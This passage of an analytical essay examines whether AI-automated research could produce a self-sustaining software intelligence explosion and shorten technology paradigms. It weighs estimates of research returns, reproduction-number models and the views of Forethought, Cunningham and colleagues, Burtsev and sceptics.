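| Choosing what to do next in AI research | Claude beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for the 2025 models | Covers single decisions |
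| OpenAI's internal use of AI for coding | its share of research computing grew 100-fold in six months | Measures use, not results |

All five point the same way, but none of them measures how fast AI itself improves. The model of software progress in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) can be used to convert them roughly into a pace of progress. Its central assumptions give thinking and computing power equal weight in research, so researchers who think four times as fast speed up progress only $4^{0.5} = 2$ times. If the help is more like having four times as many researchers, who partly duplicate each other's work, the factor is about 1.5. Even if the fourfold figure is accurate, it implies at most a doubling of the pace, and none of the measurements in the table shows a sustained doubling. METR's estimate of November 2026, that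 progress at Anthropic had about doubled, comes closest, but it is too recent to show whether the faster pace will last.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

A loop in which each improvement speeds up the next would shorten a regime far more than a one-off doubling of the pace would. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to such a loop. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency (which halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability) adds about 4.5 points. They find that in recent years efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, so one doubling of effort produces about one doubling of efficiency. For the loop to keep up its speed without more people or chips, those 4.5 points must therefore make research about twice as productive, a gain of about 15% per point.

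When Cunningham and colleagues did their calculation, Anthropic's latest model scored 16 points more than the one it released in February 2025. If AI did not speed up research then and makes it four times as fast now, research speed has risen by an average of about 9% per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues add that the gain per point has probably been increasing, so this average understates the current gain.

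The margin is smaller than the two percentages suggest. If one doubling of effort produced 1.8 doublings of efficiency, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. Estimates of this ratio for image recognition alone range from 0.8 to 2.4. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as a very loose first draft. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and conclude that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

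### How automated research could shorten a regime

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, sets out the case for a much faster pace. It considers AI systems that can do everything a human AI researcher does. The computing power used to train a leading model today could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years the number will probably be in the millions. Many of these copies could work on AI software, meaning algorithms, training data and everything else apart from chips. Software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and Forethought guesses that the doubling time could fall to one or two months even if the stock of chips stayed the same.

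If that guess is applied to a paradigm with a thousandfold improvement left, about ten doublings remain. They would take five years at six months each, or ten to twenty months at one or two months each. Davidson and Houlden, who also write for Forethought, estimate from a simulation that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress fitting into less than one, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years doing so. Their simulation assumes that nobody pauses the research for safety or legal checks, and they call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

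The main objection is that experiments limit the speed of progress. OpenAI is estimated to have used about a tenth of its 2024 research computing for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. A million new researchers would have to share the same machines. Better algorithms may also need bigger machines to be useful. In one study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If this gap comes from the algorithms themselves, progress would slow once the stock of chips stopped growing.

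Forethought replies that more efficient software also lets experiments and training runs use less computing power, so researchers can run more of them on the same chips. A survey that Davidson and Houlden cite provides some support for this. In it, AI researchers thought they would work only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. But they were guessing about a situation none of them had been in, and a 40% slowdown for each person becomes serious when a laboratory multiplies its number of researchers by thousands.

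Time is a stricter limit on AI self-improvement than computing power. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, using a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder further progress has become. If it is 1.5 and turning a research result into a working successor takes six months, an initial gain can grow 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year. Adding researchers brings the loop closer to that speed, but only a shorter development cycle can push it beyond.

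Other critics expect friction throughout the process. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that models will become central to their own development, but predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. It argues that more work is lost or repeated as laboratories add agents and computing power. This argument draws on Allen and Greaves's complexity brake. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion driven by software alone would improve algorithms more than tenfold. Davidson and Houlden, who cite them as sceptics, expect at least several tenfold improvements.

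Whoever is right about the speed, a paradigm ends only when a successor takes the lead. Suppose a paradigm has 12 years of improvement left at the current pace, and human researchers would need 15 years to find and develop something better. If automated research triples the speed of both, the paradigm stops improving after four years and a successor replaces it after five. If it triples only the speed of improvement, the paradigm still stops improving after four years but keeps its lead for another eleven, because the successor still takes 15 years to develop.

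Present evidence favours the lopsided case, in which AI speeds up improvements to existing methods more than the search for new ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, as when engineers make an existing model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take a lot of resources to test. They also think it plausible that research agents will get good at steady, measurable gains while remaining weaker at major breakthroughs. That would help the incumbent improve faster and make it harder for rivals to overtake, much as steady improvement has protected silicon chips. They point out that an advanced narrow system might still stumble on a new approach while pursuing better scores.

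### The returns parameter

Disagreements about how far the loop would run come down largely to one number, usually called $r$, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the cumulative amount of research effort doubles. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, a doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce, so $r$ decides whether progress speeds up. Ignoring the losses when many researchers work in parallel, each doubling takes

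$$2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the one before.

Forethought illustrates this with AI researchers who write papers. One AI writes a paper a month, and its first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next doubling takes only three papers, and the number needed keeps growing by half, each doubling lasts three-quarters as long as the last. The doublings then continue until they reach some physical limit, all within eight months of the start. At $r = 1$ every doubling takes the same time.

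Because $r$ applies to human researchers too, one can estimate it from past data. The best data come from image recognition, where the estimate is 1.4. Davidson and Houlden adjust this figure for their scenario.

| Adjustment | Estimate of $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (training efficiency in image recognition) | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and prompting add further gains | 4 |
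| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit ever-larger machines | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both progress that quickly fizzles out and very rapid acceleration. The intermediate figures matter more than the median because each adjustment is a judgement, and several are large enough that another researcher's choices could move the answer across the threshold of 1.

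### Why shorter regimes would make it harder to predict the returns

The image-recognition data cover 2012 to 2022, entirely within the deep-learning regime. An estimate based on such data can guide forecasts for years if regimes last for decades. But if regimes last only five years, ten years of data would mix two regimes, and any forecast would be about a third.

An old estimate could be wrong in either direction. Returns usually worsen as a paradigm nears its limits, so an estimate from late in one regime will be too low for a successor with most of its improvements still to come. An estimate from an unusually productive regime will be too high if the next one is ordinary. Forethought lists estimates for other kinds of software that range from 0.8 for computer chess, through 1.6 for reinforcement learning, to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. If the doubling time starts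 at one month and we ignore limits, ten doublings would lengthen it to almost six months at the chess figure and shorten it to about two days at the reinforcement-learning figure.

Forethought suggests looking at algorithms in general to estimate how quickly a very different kind of AI might become more efficient. In one analysis of many families of algorithms, almost half had barely become more efficient on very large problems over several decades. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled in less than a year. A new AI paradigm could fall into any of these groups.

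Burtsev's model shows the same problem inside a single regime. In his example, research gets harder in proportion to $2/(1 - x)$, where $x$ is the share of the paradigm's potential already used. If the gain from AI's help stays at 3, the reproduction number is 1.5 at the start and falls to 1 when a third of the potential is gone. Someone who measured it at the start would expect a self-sustaining acceleration, but by the time half the potential is gone the number is 0.75, which is too low to sustain one. Burtsev notes that a major scientific or architectural advance could extend the limit or change the gain, so the measurements would have to be redone.

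Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their model leaves out both a radical paradigm shift and the possibility that the current paradigm stops yielding progress soon after AI takes over the research. They say it therefore underestimates the extreme outcomes at both ends. The better automated research works, the more this omission matters, because AI systems that became good at finding new paradigms would soon make estimates based on the current one obsolete.

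### Who extrapolates, and who refuses to

Few people argue directly from shrinking lifetimes to the future of AI, but many more rely on the wider idea that technology accelerates by its own logic. Fisher and Severini trace this idea from Kurzweil to the heads of AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised "Moore's Law for everything", and Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, treats continuing exponential growth as inevitable in *The Coming Wave* (2023). Both claims are about how fast technology improves. Faster improvement implies shorter-lived paradigms only if the total improvement possible within each paradigm stays fixed, which it did not in computing.

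Garrett does estimate how long paradigms last. He calls AI a meta-technology, meaning that it speeds up innovation in every field, including its own, and calculates that a paradigm would last less than 20 years once growth passes a certain rate. Deep learning fits his formula poorly. The effective computing power behind the leading models, which counts both more chips and better algorithms, has been growing more than tenfold a year. At that rate, deep learning would cover his millionfold range in six years, but it still leads after 14. Either its range is far larger or effective computing power is the wrong measure of its progress.

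*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, estimates that AI research effort is growing about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human researchers. Once AI effort is comparable to human effort, it argues, a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. At that pace, the eleven years from the transistor to the chip would have taken about 13 months. The paper predicts uneven progress, with mathematics and computer science far ahead of fields such as drug development that depend on slow experiments. Its argument could be right even if paradigm lifetimes have never shortened before, because it relies on the growth of AI research effort rather than on a long historical trend. Its weak point is the assumption that so much extra research effort would produce progress at close to the usual rate.

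Modis rejects such forecasts because he disputes the shape of the curve. Others reject them because they doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead, and Fisher and Severini include the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu in this group. Acemoglu limited his own estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years. He expects those effects to be modest, partly because models that learn from human behaviour may do no better than people at tasks without a clear measure of success.

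Forecasts of acceleration and forecasts of levelling off both have a poor record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had derived a law of acceleration from the growth of coal output, expected progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but internet use in the United States has reached about 92%.
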